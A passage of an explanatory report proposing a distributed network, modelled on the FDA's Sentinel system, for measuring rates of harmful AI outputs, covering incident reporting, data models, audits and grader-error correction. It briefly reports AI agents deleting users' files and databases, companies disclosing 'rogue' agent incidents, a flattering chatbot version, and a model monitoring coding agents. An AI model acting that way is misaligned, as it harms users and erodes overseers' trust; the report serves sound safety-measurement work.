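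Even a robust signal doesn't measure risk. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these ratios to compare the safety of drugs, and the same should apply to ranking AI models by complaints about them.

### Limits on a risk from case reports

Reports can still put limits on a risk. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, derived these:

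$$\frac{\text{reports of the harm with the drug}}{\text{treatments with the drug}} \;\le\; \text{risk} \;\le\; \frac{\text{reports of the harm with the drug}}{\text{all reports about the drug}}$$

The lower limit is valid if the reports are genuine and there is no more than one report per case on average, because under-reporting can then only make its numerator too small.

The harm's share of the reports is an upper limit on its risk if there is at most one bad episode per treatment on average, and if people are at least as likely to report this harm as the drug's other bad effects. If every treatment led to exactly one bad episode and people reported all kinds equally often, the share would equal the risk. If some treatments cause no bad episode, or if people report this harm more readily than others, the share will be larger than the risk. The second assumption, about reporting, is usually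 reasonable for a serious harm.

Caster and colleagues tried the method on Pandemrix, a vaccine from the 2009 flu pandemic that researchers later linked to narcolepsy in children and adolescents. They used only reports received by 15 August 2010, to avoid the effect of the publicity that followed.

| | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of narcolepsy after Pandemrix | 1 | 6 |
| All reports about Pandemrix | 177 | 834 |
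| Young people vaccinated | 688,566 | about 1.6 million |
| Lower limit, per 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Upper limit, per 100,000 | 565 | 719 |
| Risk found by epidemiological studies, per 100,000 | 6.7 | 12.6 |

The limits contain the true figure in both countries, but Finland's upper limit is almost 4,000 times its lower one, and the lower one is based on a single report. Limits this wide might be enough to decide whether a risk is tolerable when there is no other evidence, but they can't show whether the risk has doubled.

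Nobody seems to have applied this method to AI. The lower limit should be easy to apply. If a company confirms that 50 different users received unsafe help with self-harm in a week when it had 10 million users, the rate was at least 0.5 per 100,000 users. The upper limit is riskier. People may be much less likely to report a fabricated fact than a refusal or a slow answer, so fabricated facts could make up a smaller share of the reports than their true rate. The upper limit seems safer for conspicuous failures, such as an agent deleting someone's files.

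### What the existing AI reports count

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to their responses. The developer can divide the number of thumbs-downs by the number of responses served to get a complaint rate, but a thumbs-down may only mean that the model refused a request. Users can also give bad behaviour a thumbs-up. After OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in spring 2025, it said that training on users' ratings had probably made the problem worse. There seems to be no published comparison of these ratings with a measured rate of harmful outputs. A developer that already grades a random sample of its traffic could make one with fairly little extra work.

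Public incident databases mostly depend on what journalists and companies choose to publish. One entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), covers an unknown number of events, since its AI-generated summary of press coverage describes data loss by "multiple developers".

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic has more entries because it described more incidents in enough detail to include, so the counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Ranking companies by this count would penalise Anthropic for publishing those details.

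Company disclosures also depend on when the company starts disclosing. OpenAI published its first six reports under a new framework in mid-September 2026, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two of the latest cases, even though it had rated them "critical". A chart by publication date would misleadingly show a sudden rise in the autumn. OpenAI also planned for the framework to cover training and evaluation as well as deployment, according to Fortune (2026), so no single denominator would work for the whole list.

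Staff also miss incidents. OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. AINews reports that the monitor caught every incident employees had reported, as well as others that would have gone unnoticed. This is the same kind of comparison as the Valencia study, but we can't calculate $f$ from it without the number of extra incidents.

Legal duties could make reporting more complete, but they cover few events. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, but the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027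 and August 2028.

California has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, normally within 15 days. The term covers, for example, deaths or injuries after a loss of control, but not ordinary bad advice. Even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

These thresholds suit emergency alerts to a regulator, but almost none of the harmful outputs counted in OpenAI's published rates would meet them. We could therefore learn very little about those rates from a year without a mandatory report.

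### Noticing harms that nobody was counting

Reports are most useful for discovering new kinds of harm. Users can describe harms that a grader misses because its definition doesn't cover them, and one well-documented case is enough to show that a harm happens. Cutroneo and colleagues consider reports the best source for rare, serious events that are strongly attributable to a drug, and prefer health records for events that are common even without the drug, such as heart attacks. By that logic, reports should be good for discovering that agents sometimes delete databases, but poor for discovering that a chatbot slightly worsens its users' loneliness.

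Investigators need reports detailed enough to define the type of case they describe. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it. With those records, a coordinating centre could write a definition from the first few cases and ask every data partner to count the cases that fit it.

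Drug safety already works this way, and one case shows how easily the definition can go wrong. In 2011 the FDA noticed unexpectedly many reports of coeliac disease in people taking olmesartan, a blood-pressure drug, and Mini-Sentinel then counted diagnoses among its data partners' patients. Caster and colleagues' figures work out at 26 cases per 100,000 olmesartan users, compared with 32 to 41 for five other blood-pressure drugs, so the crude count did not support the signal. But in 2013 the FDA added a warning to olmesartan about a severe bowel disease that resembles coeliac disease. The reports had pointed to a real harm under the wrong name, so counting coeliac diagnoses was a poor way to find it.

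## Set up the network and send the query

Once investigators know what to count, they have to get the same count from many organisations without seeing the records. Sentinel's staff have had a lot of practice at this, completing 784 analyses between 2016 and December 2025, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), minutes of the agency's talks with drug companies about the fees that help pay for Sentinel.

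### One query from start to finish

One Sentinel analysis concerned alosetron, a drug for women with severe irritable bowel syndrome. Alosetron can cause ischaemic colitis, an injury to the bowel from poor blood flow, so the FDA attached special conditions to its use. In 2016 the agency relaxed some of them, for example by making training optional for prescribers. It later wanted to know how often women who started the drug between 2016 and 2020 developed ischaemic colitis. An AI developer that loosens a safeguard would similarly want to know how often harmful outputs occur afterward.

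Her, Malenfant and colleagues (2018), in *A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis*, describe the route that a Sentinel query takes:

1. The FDA sends its question to the Sentinel Operations Center, the network's coordinating centre, which the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute leads.
2. Staff from both organisations turn the question into lists of codes for the drug, the diagnosis and any other characteristics that matter. They also decide which patients to include.
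3. The centre feeds these lists into a reusable program, tests it and packages it.
4. The centre posts the package on a secure website that uses PopMedNet, open-source software for networks of this kind. Each data partner collects the package with a small program on its own computer that works like an inbox.
5. The partner's staff review the package and run it on their records.
6. They review the results and send them back through PopMedNet.
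7. The centre combines the results from all the partners and reports to the FDA.

The centre reuses programs so that it doesn't have to write new code for every question. One program counts how many people take a drug, another measures how often an event happens among them, and another compares people taking one drug with people taking a different one. The program for event rates was used most between 2022 and 2024, in 38 analyses, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). For alosetron, the rates of ischaemic colitis were consistent with those in the prescribing information. The FDA used this result, along with other evidence, to end the special conditions.

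Individual records stay with the partner because the program saves patient-level data separately from summary results. It writes a data set with details of each patient, stripped of identifiers, to a folder that stays behind the partner's firewall. It writes the summary results to another folder, and only that folder's contents go back to the centre. PopMedNet gives the centre no remote access to the partner's records.

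When Her and colleagues surveyed the partners, staff at 11 of the 16 that replied still had to move the folders by hand to a place that PopMedNet could reach. Moving them by hand is tolerable for a single exchange, but not for distributed regression, which can need many exchanges to produce one answer.

An AI network could copy most of these steps. The second would be the hard one because there would be no codes to list, so the package would have to include a grader or rely on labels the partner had already produced.

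### One layout for everyone's records

The Sentinel Common Data Model has separate tables for diagnoses, procedures, dispensed drugs and so on, and it preserves the codes from the original records.

It also records when each patient was enrolled with the insurer. If a woman was enrolled for six months and has no claim for colitis in that time, she probably wasn't treated for it, but we couldn't infer this if she had left the insurer. Analysts can therefore restrict the denominator to the time when the partner would have seen an event.

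Each time a partner refreshes its data, it runs a program that checks more than 900 parameters and lists errors and oddities for its staff to investigate. The FDA has also extended the data model, adding a table in 2018 that links mothers to their infants and another in 2023 for information that software extracts from doctors' notes. AI companies would need something like the 2023 table, because a grader's label is also information that software extracts from text.

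The main alternative is the OMOP model, which grew out of the same request from the FDA. OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), an international research community founded in 2014, uses and maintains it. OMOP can hold more kinds of data, including hospital records, doctors' notes and images. Users can also query it in SQL, a common database language, whereas Sentinel's programs need SAS, which is paid software.

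OMOP's users translate local codes into standard terms so that one study can include hospitals with different coding systems. *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data* notes that this takes effort and can lose information. For example, if a hospital has separate codes for mild and severe colitis but the standard vocabulary has only one term, researchers who use the standard term can't distinguish the two. Sentinel's model avoids that loss, but its analysts have to list every original code that might be relevant.

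The FDA decides which queries go out through Sentinel, sometimes at the request of other federal agencies. In OHDSI, any researcher can propose a study, and each data holder decides whether to join.

The same review scored OMOP 21 out of 24 and Sentinel's model 16. But its criteria were things like popularity and available tools, and none tested whether a network's results are correct. For AI, it seems wiser to keep the original values at first, as Sentinel does, because there is no agreed vocabulary of harmful outputs yet and a company couldn't redo a bad translation after deleting the conversations.

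### What Sentinel could and couldn't answer

As of April 2024, Sentinel's database covered over 371 million patient identifiers and 1.3 billion person-years, or about three and a half years per identifier. Some 128.7 million people were actively enrolled and adding new records. (The review's figure of 500.1 million identifiers is higher, possibly because it includes later data.)

The FDA worked on 86 studies through Sentinel between 2022 and 2024. The studies contributed to four changes to drug labels, one product withdrawal and five reviews of applications to market a drug. In 17 studies, the FDA concluded it didn't need to act. One of the label changes began with a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low on a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to measure how many children took these drugs and how often they had low blood sugar, then added a warning.

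Monitoring new drugs took longer. Sentinel had 12 drugs to monitor under plans made when the FDA approved them, and for seven of these, staff were still checking whether enough people took the drug to study it. A popular chatbot would rarely have too few users to study.

The FDA can also use Sentinel to look for unexpected harms by scanning many diagnoses for any that are unusually common after people take a drug. By the end of 2024, two of these scans had raised alarms that the FDA investigated further. It closed both without a full evaluation.

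Sentinel often can't answer the question. Before the FDA orders a manufacturer to study a serious risk, it must decide whether Sentinel's standard data and programs would be sufficient instead. Between 2022 and 2024, it found them insufficient for 134 safety concerns. By the end of 2024, it had found them sufficient for only 26 serious risks identified during drug reviews, including those from before 2022. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Sentinel, because the FDA generally documents why Sentinel is insufficient only when it goes on to order a study.

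The Sentinel Operations Center lists the causes. The table leaves out concerns that were mainly about pregnancy, and one concern can have several causes.

| Why Sentinel was insufficient | Safety concerns | Of these, affecting the outcome | Of these, affecting adjustment for patient differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacked structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 | 23 | 30 |
| Codes couldn't identify the condition or other clinical facts well enough | 43 | 29 | 12 |
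| Nobody had validated a way to find it from codes | 25 | 21 | – |
| Needed free text, such as doctors' notes | 25 | 9 | 22 |
| Patients' records covered too short a time | 25 | 20 | 7 |
| Needed a link to another data source | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Couldn't see over-the-counter medicines | 9 | – | 9 |
| Too few patients | 3 | – | – |
| Lacked hospital inpatient data | 2 | – | 0 |
| Standard programs couldn't do the analysis | 1 | – | – |

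The problem was usually that the records lacked the necessary facts or stored them in a form the programs couldn't use. It was almost never size or software.

Infections were the largest group of outcomes that Sentinel couldn't study, with 18 concerns. Eight were about progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection. Researchers already had a validated method for finding it in insurance claims, and 90% of the flagged cases were real. The FDA still wanted either a review of medical charts or a method developed in patients with multiple sclerosis, the group the drugs were meant for. AI companies should expect a similar problem, because a grader that works well on one company's conversations may do worse on another's.

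AI records would have different gaps. A network could study harmful outputs directly, because a complete log contains everything the model wrote. But the logs would often be insufficient for studying injuries or making comparisons that depend on users' age or health.

### The FDA's plan to centralise Sentinel

The FDA now plans to replace the distributed network. According to the FDA's minutes for 20 November 2025, Sentinel 3.0 would put all the data on one central platform, where FDA staff could analyse it directly. At an earlier meeting, the FDA said its aims included efficiency and the flexibility to respond to emergencies.

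The FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026) describes three planned contracts. A data broker would acquire health records from many sources, remove identifiers and license the records to the FDA. Another contractor would operate the government's platform, and a third would help with the science. This was market research, so the FDA hadn't awarded the contracts yet.

Meanwhile, the old network continues on temporary contracts. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists one for Harvard Pilgrim worth up to $31.7 million. It began in March 2026 and could run until September 2027, which comes to about $21 million a year if the FDA spends all of it. The FDA (2026) also announced in June 2026 that it intended to extend the contract for coordinating BEST, its distributed network for vaccines and other biological products, during the transition.

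The FDA asked drug companies for fees to maintain Sentinel rather than expand it, and the two sides agreed in principle on resources in January 2026. The wider fee proposal, for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, is due to reach Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

This weakens the case for leaving records in place, at least for health data. But companies already license health records with the identifiers removed, and removing a name from a table of insurance claims is much easier than anonymising a long conversation about someone's marriage. A distributed network therefore still seems more realistic for AI. However, the people with the questions couldn't run the analysis themselves, which is the drawback the FDA wants to escape.

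### A proposed common data model for AI records

The following is a proposal for the smallest layout that seems workable. No AI company seems to use it. Each response would have these fields:

| Field | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Model version | An identifier that changes whenever the developer changes the model or its settings |
| System prompt class | The type of standing instructions, such as general assistant, companion, customer service or coding |
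| Product | Consumer app, business API or agent |
| Language | The main language of the response |
| Tool access | None, web search, running code, or acting on files and accounts |
| Date | The day of the response, in one agreed time zone |
| User stratum | A broad group, such as adult, under 18 or unknown |
| Grader version | The grader, its instructions and the definition of harm it applied |
| Label | The severity level, or "not graded" |

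The grader version and label should go in a separate table, because a partner might regrade the same response with a better grader. The text would stay in the company's ordinary storage, where its own staff could find it using a random number on each row. A program could then count labels without opening a conversation.

The network would also need a coverage table, which would serve the same purpose as enrolment in Sentinel. For each day, product and model version, the table would show how many responses the company served, how many it still stored and how many it allowed the grader to read.

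Companies could run automatic checks before each query, as Sentinel's partners do. The checks might look for model versions that appear before their release date, labels without a grader version, or a daily total that suddenly halves. They should also compare the total in the coverage table with the number of rows.

### What would break the model

Silent updates are probably the most serious threat. A developer can change a model's weights, system prompt or safety filter while customers keep using the same model name. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour varied more within deployments than between them, which suggests that this matters in practice. The version field should therefore change with every such update. A business using the model through an API may never learn of the change, so the developer would have to send it the current identifier with each response.

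Retention periods also differ. Suppose a query covers the past 90 days, and one partner deletes conversations after 30 days while another keeps them for a year. The first partner's rate would cover only the last 30 days, and a problem that the developer fixed two months ago would appear only in the second partner's results. Partners could avoid this by grading a random sample every day and keeping the labels after deleting the text, but nobody could regrade the old responses if the definition changed.

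When a business uses a model through an API, both the business and the model's host may store the same response, and a simple sum would count it twice. The easiest rule is for the host to count all the traffic it serves, and for businesses to count only responses from models they host themselves. Businesses could still run the query separately as a check on the host.

The same user may appear at several companies, which is harder to fix. Suppose companies A and B each have 1 million users in a week, and 400,000 people use both. Each company finds 400 users who received a harmful output. Adding the counts gives 800 out of 2 million, or 40 per 100,000. But only 1.6 million different people use the two companies. If the two groups of 400 don't overlap, the true rate is 50 per 100,000, and if they are the same 400 people, it is 25 per 100,000.

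To find out whether accounts at different companies belong to the same person, the companies would have to link them, perhaps through scrambled email addresses. That would create a new privacy risk and miss anyone who uses two addresses. It seems better to report rates per response or conversation for the whole network, and rates per user only for each company separately.

Some fields require judgement. One company might classify a role-play app as a companion and another as entertainment. Partners should keep their original category next to the shared one, so the coordinating centre can see how they translated it and send out a correction.

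### Who may ask, who may refuse and how to check

The FDA has a clear legal mandate to monitor drugs, and it can decide which questions to ask through Sentinel. Drug companies have been pressing for more access, and at a meeting on 10 December 2025 they asked for it and for more openness about why the FDA finds Sentinel insufficient. The FDA had already told them that access would depend on data use agreements.

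No regulator has an equivalent role for AI, so a network would need its own rules. It could let regulators and the coordinating centre send queries, and let outside researchers apply to an independent panel. Companies could also propose questions, but they shouldn't be able to target a single rival. The centre should send every partner the same program and publish the question before anyone runs it.

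Data partners need the right to refuse a query, because a badly written one could expose users or reveal a security weakness. In Sentinel, they review the query package before running it and the results before returning them. Letting an AI company review the results is risky, because it could find a reason to withhold an embarrassing number about its own product. The company should have to object before it runs the query, on one of a few agreed grounds, and the centre should publish any refusal. If the company finds an error or a privacy problem in the results, an independent auditor should see them before the company withholds them.

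Outsiders also need a way to check that a company ran the program on all its records. Between 2022 and 2024, Sentinel's staff posted 39 code packages and the results of 221 analyses. Other researchers can use these to inspect the methods and repeat them on their own data, but not to confirm what happened behind a partner's firewall.

Auditors could begin by comparing the coverage table with totals that the company keeps for other purposes, such as the usage records behind its bills to API customers. A cloud host could supply a separate count of the traffic it handles. A company that left a tenth of its traffic out of the coverage table would struggle to make these totals agree.

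The company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters, adds or removes a record. If the fingerprint were different when the query ran, an auditor would know that someone had changed the log. The company would have to document legitimate deletions, such as those users request. A fingerprint can't show that the log was complete in the first place.

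To test for completeness, auditors could hold conversations through ordinary accounts and later check, on the company's premises, whether the program had processed them. If a company leaves out a share $q$ of its records at random, the chance that all $m$ planted responses are still there is

$$(1-q)^m$$

With 100 planted responses, a company that omits 5% of its records has a 0.6% chance of passing. One that omits 1% has a 37% chance, and auditors would need about 300 responses to bring that down to 5%. But a company that removes only harmful responses would pass easily if all the planted ones were harmless. Auditors would need to include some responses that meet the definition of harm and use accounts the company can't recognise.

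## Label outputs at each site and correct for grader mistakes

Diagnosis codes in insurance claims are labels, and they are often wrong. Before Sentinel's investigators rely on a code to find a side effect, they check the medical charts of a sample of patients with that code. The share of those patients who had the condition is the code's positive predictive value. An AI network would have to check its graders in a similar way, and this may be the hardest part of measuring rare harms.

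### How Sentinel checks its codes

In *Validation of anaphylaxis in the Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel*, Walsh, Cutrona and colleagues (2013) tested how well diagnosis and procedure codes identify anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic reaction. They used the codes to find possible cases at eight health plans in 2009 and 2010, requested a random sample of 150 charts, and received 122 complete ones. Two physicians compared each chart with clinical criteria and confirmed 77 cases. The positive predictive value, the share of reviewed cases that were confirmed, was therefore 63.1% (95% confidence interval 53.9% to 71.7%).

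Using only the best-performing codes raised the positive predictive value to 75.0%, but these codes found only 66% of the cases. That is presumably 66% of the cases the original codes had found, because the physicians reviewed only patients who had those codes. A study like this can't show how many cases the codes missed altogether.

According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Validation of Anaphylaxis Cases*, the physicians also had to read what doctors had written, in extracts of medical records with direct identifiers removed. So even a network designed to return only summaries needs somebody to read a few records.

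A validation for one condition or data partner doesn't cover others. *Validation of acute myocardial infarction in the Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel* (2013) reports an overall positive predictive value of 86.0% for heart attacks, but the figure ranged from 76.3% to 94.3% across four data partners. Some of that spread could be chance, since there were only 143 charts in total. For newer algorithms, *Development of Interoperable Computable Phenotype Algorithms for Adverse Events of Special Interest* reports positive predictive values of 93.3% for anaphylaxis and 47.2% for Guillain–Barré syndrome, after reviewers set aside cases with too little evidence.

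### The correction for grader mistakes

Let $r$ be the true rate of harmful outputs, $s$ the grader's sensitivity and $f$ its false positive rate. The grader flags a share $s$ of the harmful outputs and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

Collecting the terms in $r$ gives $m = f + r(s - f)$, and therefore

$$r = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich et al., 2026) sets out the derivation and its limits. If $s = f$, the grader flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so its flags provide no information about the harm rate, and the formula is undefined because its denominator is zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends the same correction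 when one language model judges another's answers.

The table shows how a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate would label a million responses at two true rates of harmful outputs.

| | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 900 | 9 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 999 | 1,000 |
| Measured rate | 0.19% | 101 per 100,000 |
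| Positive predictive value | 47% | 0.9% |

At the higher rate, the grader reports almost twice the true figure. At the lower rate, it still finds nine of the ten harmful responses but reports a rate about 100 times too high. It would also be a poor way to track improvement. If OpenAI's self-harm rates of 5.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 for GPT-5.4 were correct, this grader would report 104.5 and 103.3.

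Medical networks can measure very low rates. *COVID-19 Vaccines in Children with Cow's Milk and Food Allergies* cites a rate of 1.31 cases of anaphylaxis per million vaccine doses from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network. If about 63% of the coded cases there were real, as in Mini-Sentinel, there was less than one false case per million doses, because doctors seldom enter a code for anaphylaxis when nothing has happened. Even an AI grader that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless responses makes this kind of error about 1,000 times as often.

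### Why the correction becomes unstable

The correction works perfectly if investigators know $s$ and $f$ exactly, but in practice they have to estimate both. The next table shows the corrected rate when their estimate of $f$ is slightly wrong. The grader is the same as before, with an actual false positive rate of 0.10%.

| Investigators' estimate of $f$ | Corrected rate if the truth is 100 per 100,000 | Corrected rate if the truth is 1 per 100,000 |
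|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 111 | 12.1 |
| 0.10% | 100 | 1.0 |
| 0.11% | 89 | −10.1 |

An error of this size is quite likely. If reviewers check the grader on 100,000 responses known to be harmless, they should see about 100 wrong flags, give or take 10. A difference of 10 is enough to make the estimated rate of the rarer harm either 12 times too high or negative.

Negative rates occur in practice, and Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, list them as one of the method's two main problems, the other being that people treat a test's accuracy as certain. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often AI systems recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. The correction gave sensible results on Amazon data, but on MovieLens, a film dataset, the specificity estimate rested on three labels, and three of the four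 corrected rates were below zero. Rounding a negative rate up to zero would be misleading, because it would look like evidence of safety when the data could not separate the harm from the grader's mistakes.

A survey of Covid antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in 2020 had the same weakness. Of 3,330 people, 50 tested positive, or 1.5%. The test had given 2 false positives among 401 samples known to be negative, or 0.5%. After adjusting for test errors and the county's population, the survey estimated that 2.75% of residents had antibodies, with a range of 2.01% to 3.49%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (Baxter, 2020) accounts more fully for uncertainty in the false-positive rate and gives a range of 0.09% to 3.51%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) concludes that zero was plausible on the statistics alone, though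 common sense ruled it out.

The formula for the variance shows where the uncertainty comes from:

$$\text{Var}(\hat r) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + r^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{k_1} + (1-r)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{k_0}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses graded, and $k_1$ and $k_0$ are the numbers of known harmful and known harmless responses used to check the grader. For a rare harm, $r^2$ is tiny and $(1-r)^2$ is almost 1, so uncertainty about false positives matters far more than uncertainty about sensitivity. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, with perhaps ten labels of each kind, then allocating the remaining labels where they reduce uncertainty most. For rare harms, nearly all the remaining labels would go to harmless responses.

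Correcting for a grader's false positives takes far more data as harmful outputs become rarer. To estimate a true rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 20%, investigators would need roughly 120,000 known harmless responses. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, they would need about 1.2 billion. At that lower rate, reviewers who read 10 million random responses would expect to find 100 harmful ones, enough to estimate the rate to the same precision without a grader. When false positives greatly outnumber harmful outputs, the correction can need more human work than it saves.

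*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with several more efficient methods. One family, prediction-powered inference, starts from the rate that humans find in a random sample and uses the grader only to make that estimate more precise. With a poor grader, the estimate moves back towards the human one instead of becoming unstable. However, the human sample must still contain enough harmful outputs, and Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can be biased if that sample differs from the traffic.

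### Review the flagged responses again

It is usually cheaper to check what the grader flagged. The positive predictive value is the harmful share of the flagged outputs, $sr/m$, so the true rate is also

$$r = \frac{m \times \text{PPV}}{s}$$

Among 10 million responses with a true harm rate of 1 in 100,000, 100 are harmful. A grader with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of these, along with about 10,000 harmless responses. If a careful panel reads every flagged response and confirms the 90, dividing by the sensitivity gives the correct total of 100. This takes about 10,000 readings, while the correction needed more than a billion.

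The panel will make mistakes too. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful responses it sees and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. It would then confirm about 86 harmful responses and 100 harmless ones, which gives a rate of 1.9 per 100,000, almost twice the true rate. But the two reviews together have a false positive rate of 0.1% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000. That makes false positives about as common as harmful responses, as they were in the easy case, so the Rogan–Gladen correction works reasonably well again.

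A stronger model could do the second review if it makes different mistakes from the first grader. The same model, run again with similar instructions, would probably repeat many of its errors. Investigators should also measure the second reviewer's accuracy on flagged responses, because harmless responses that the first grader wrongly flagged are likely to be harder to grade than average.

This two-step method doesn't find the harmful responses that the first grader missed. In the example, there are 10 among almost 10 million unflagged responses, and a panel that read 100,000 unflagged responses at random would most likely find none. The first grader should therefore flag borderline responses, even if this gives the panel more to read, and somebody still has to search the unflagged responses efficiently.

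### Sample risky items more often, then undo it

Pinterest's risk-weighted sampling is one way to do that. The risk score $s_j$ comes from a safety model that Pinterest already uses, and the system combines it with the item's views, $C_j$, into a sampling weight:

$$w_j = C_j^{\,\nu}\,(s_j^{\,\gamma} + \epsilon), \qquad p_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Each draw selects item $j$ with probability $p_j$. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect that probability, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small number $\epsilon$ gives every item some chance of selection, including items the safety model scores as harmless. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

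A sample drawn this way contains far too many violations. To undo that, the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator divides each sampled item by its chance of selection:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

The sums run over the sampled items, and $Y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1,000 chatbot responses have one reader each. A filter marks 100 as risky, and each of those gets nine times the weight of an ordinary response. The table shows what 200 draws would produce on average.

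| | Risky | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 900 |
| Harmful responses | 20 | 9 |
| Chance of selection in each draw | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Draws | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful draws | 20 | 1 |

The true rate is 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%. The sample contains 21 harmful draws out of 200, or 10.5%. With the weights, the estimate is

$$\frac{20 \times 200 + 1 \times 1{,}800}{100 \times 200 + 100 \times 1{,}800} = \frac{5{,}800}{200{,}000} = 2.9\%$$

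The estimate is no longer distorted, and it is slightly more precise, with a standard error of about 1.0 percentage points compared with 1.2 for 200 responses drawn purely at random.

The unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. With $a_i = C_i/p_i$, its formula is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

The effective sample size here is 122, although reviewers read 200 responses. It falls even as precision improves because it doesn't reflect the benefit of finding 21 harmful responses where a random sample would find about 6. Dobi and colleagues therefore also monitor the number of violations in the sample.

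In production, including the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples. In a simulation, increasing $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 made the 95% range 46% narrower, but at $\gamma = 4$ the range was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. When the team simulated a risk score that had become much worse at spotting violations, the estimate stayed accurate on average, but its range widened by 63%. An out-of-date filter would therefore mainly increase the number of labels needed for the same precision, provided that every response still had a chance of selection.

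Weighting makes some grader mistakes distort the estimate more than others. In the example, wrongly flagging one ordinary response adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate, while wrongly flagging a risky one adds 0.1. The grader's average accuracy on a convenient test set could therefore be the wrong number to use in a correction. Dobi and colleagues measure accuracy on items drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample and weight the results the same way.

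### How Pinterest checks its model's labels

Pinterest labels its samples with a language model that can also read images and follows a written policy that experts have reviewed. Before a measurement goes live, Pinterest compares the rate based on the model's labels with the rate based on the majority vote of three human reviewers, and the difference must fall within a limit set for that policy. The model must also do well enough on a "gold set" that policy experts have labelled. Once the measurement is live, people check a random part of the sample every day.

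Dobi and colleagues also compared several labellers with one trained human reviewer, using the experts' labels as the truth. These are the results for one policy.

| Labeller | Sensitivity, compared with one reviewer | False positive rate, compared with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviewers | +3.3 points | −1.9 points |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −8.0 points | −2.7 points |
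| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 points | +3.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 points | −2.7 points |
| Majority of three language model labels | −5.0 points | −2.7 points |

The three single models differ in sensitivity by up to 18 points on the same content under the same policy. If each AI company chose its own grader, differences like these would look like differences between the companies' products. The table also suggests that a single human reviewer isn't a good enough standard for checking a grader.

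As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a harm measured at 1 per 100,000, that threshold would be one in a million. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 3 million harmless responses and find none wrongly flagged to be confident that the grader's false positive rate was below the threshold.

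Because false positives push the measured rate of a rare violation upwards, Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect. Staff rerun the labelling and send the most influential violations to experts. This is sensible for Pinterest's own use, but an AI company that investigated every rise in its harm rate and accepted every fall would gradually bias its results downwards. A network should require the same checks for falls as for rises.

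### When the same grader works differently at different sites

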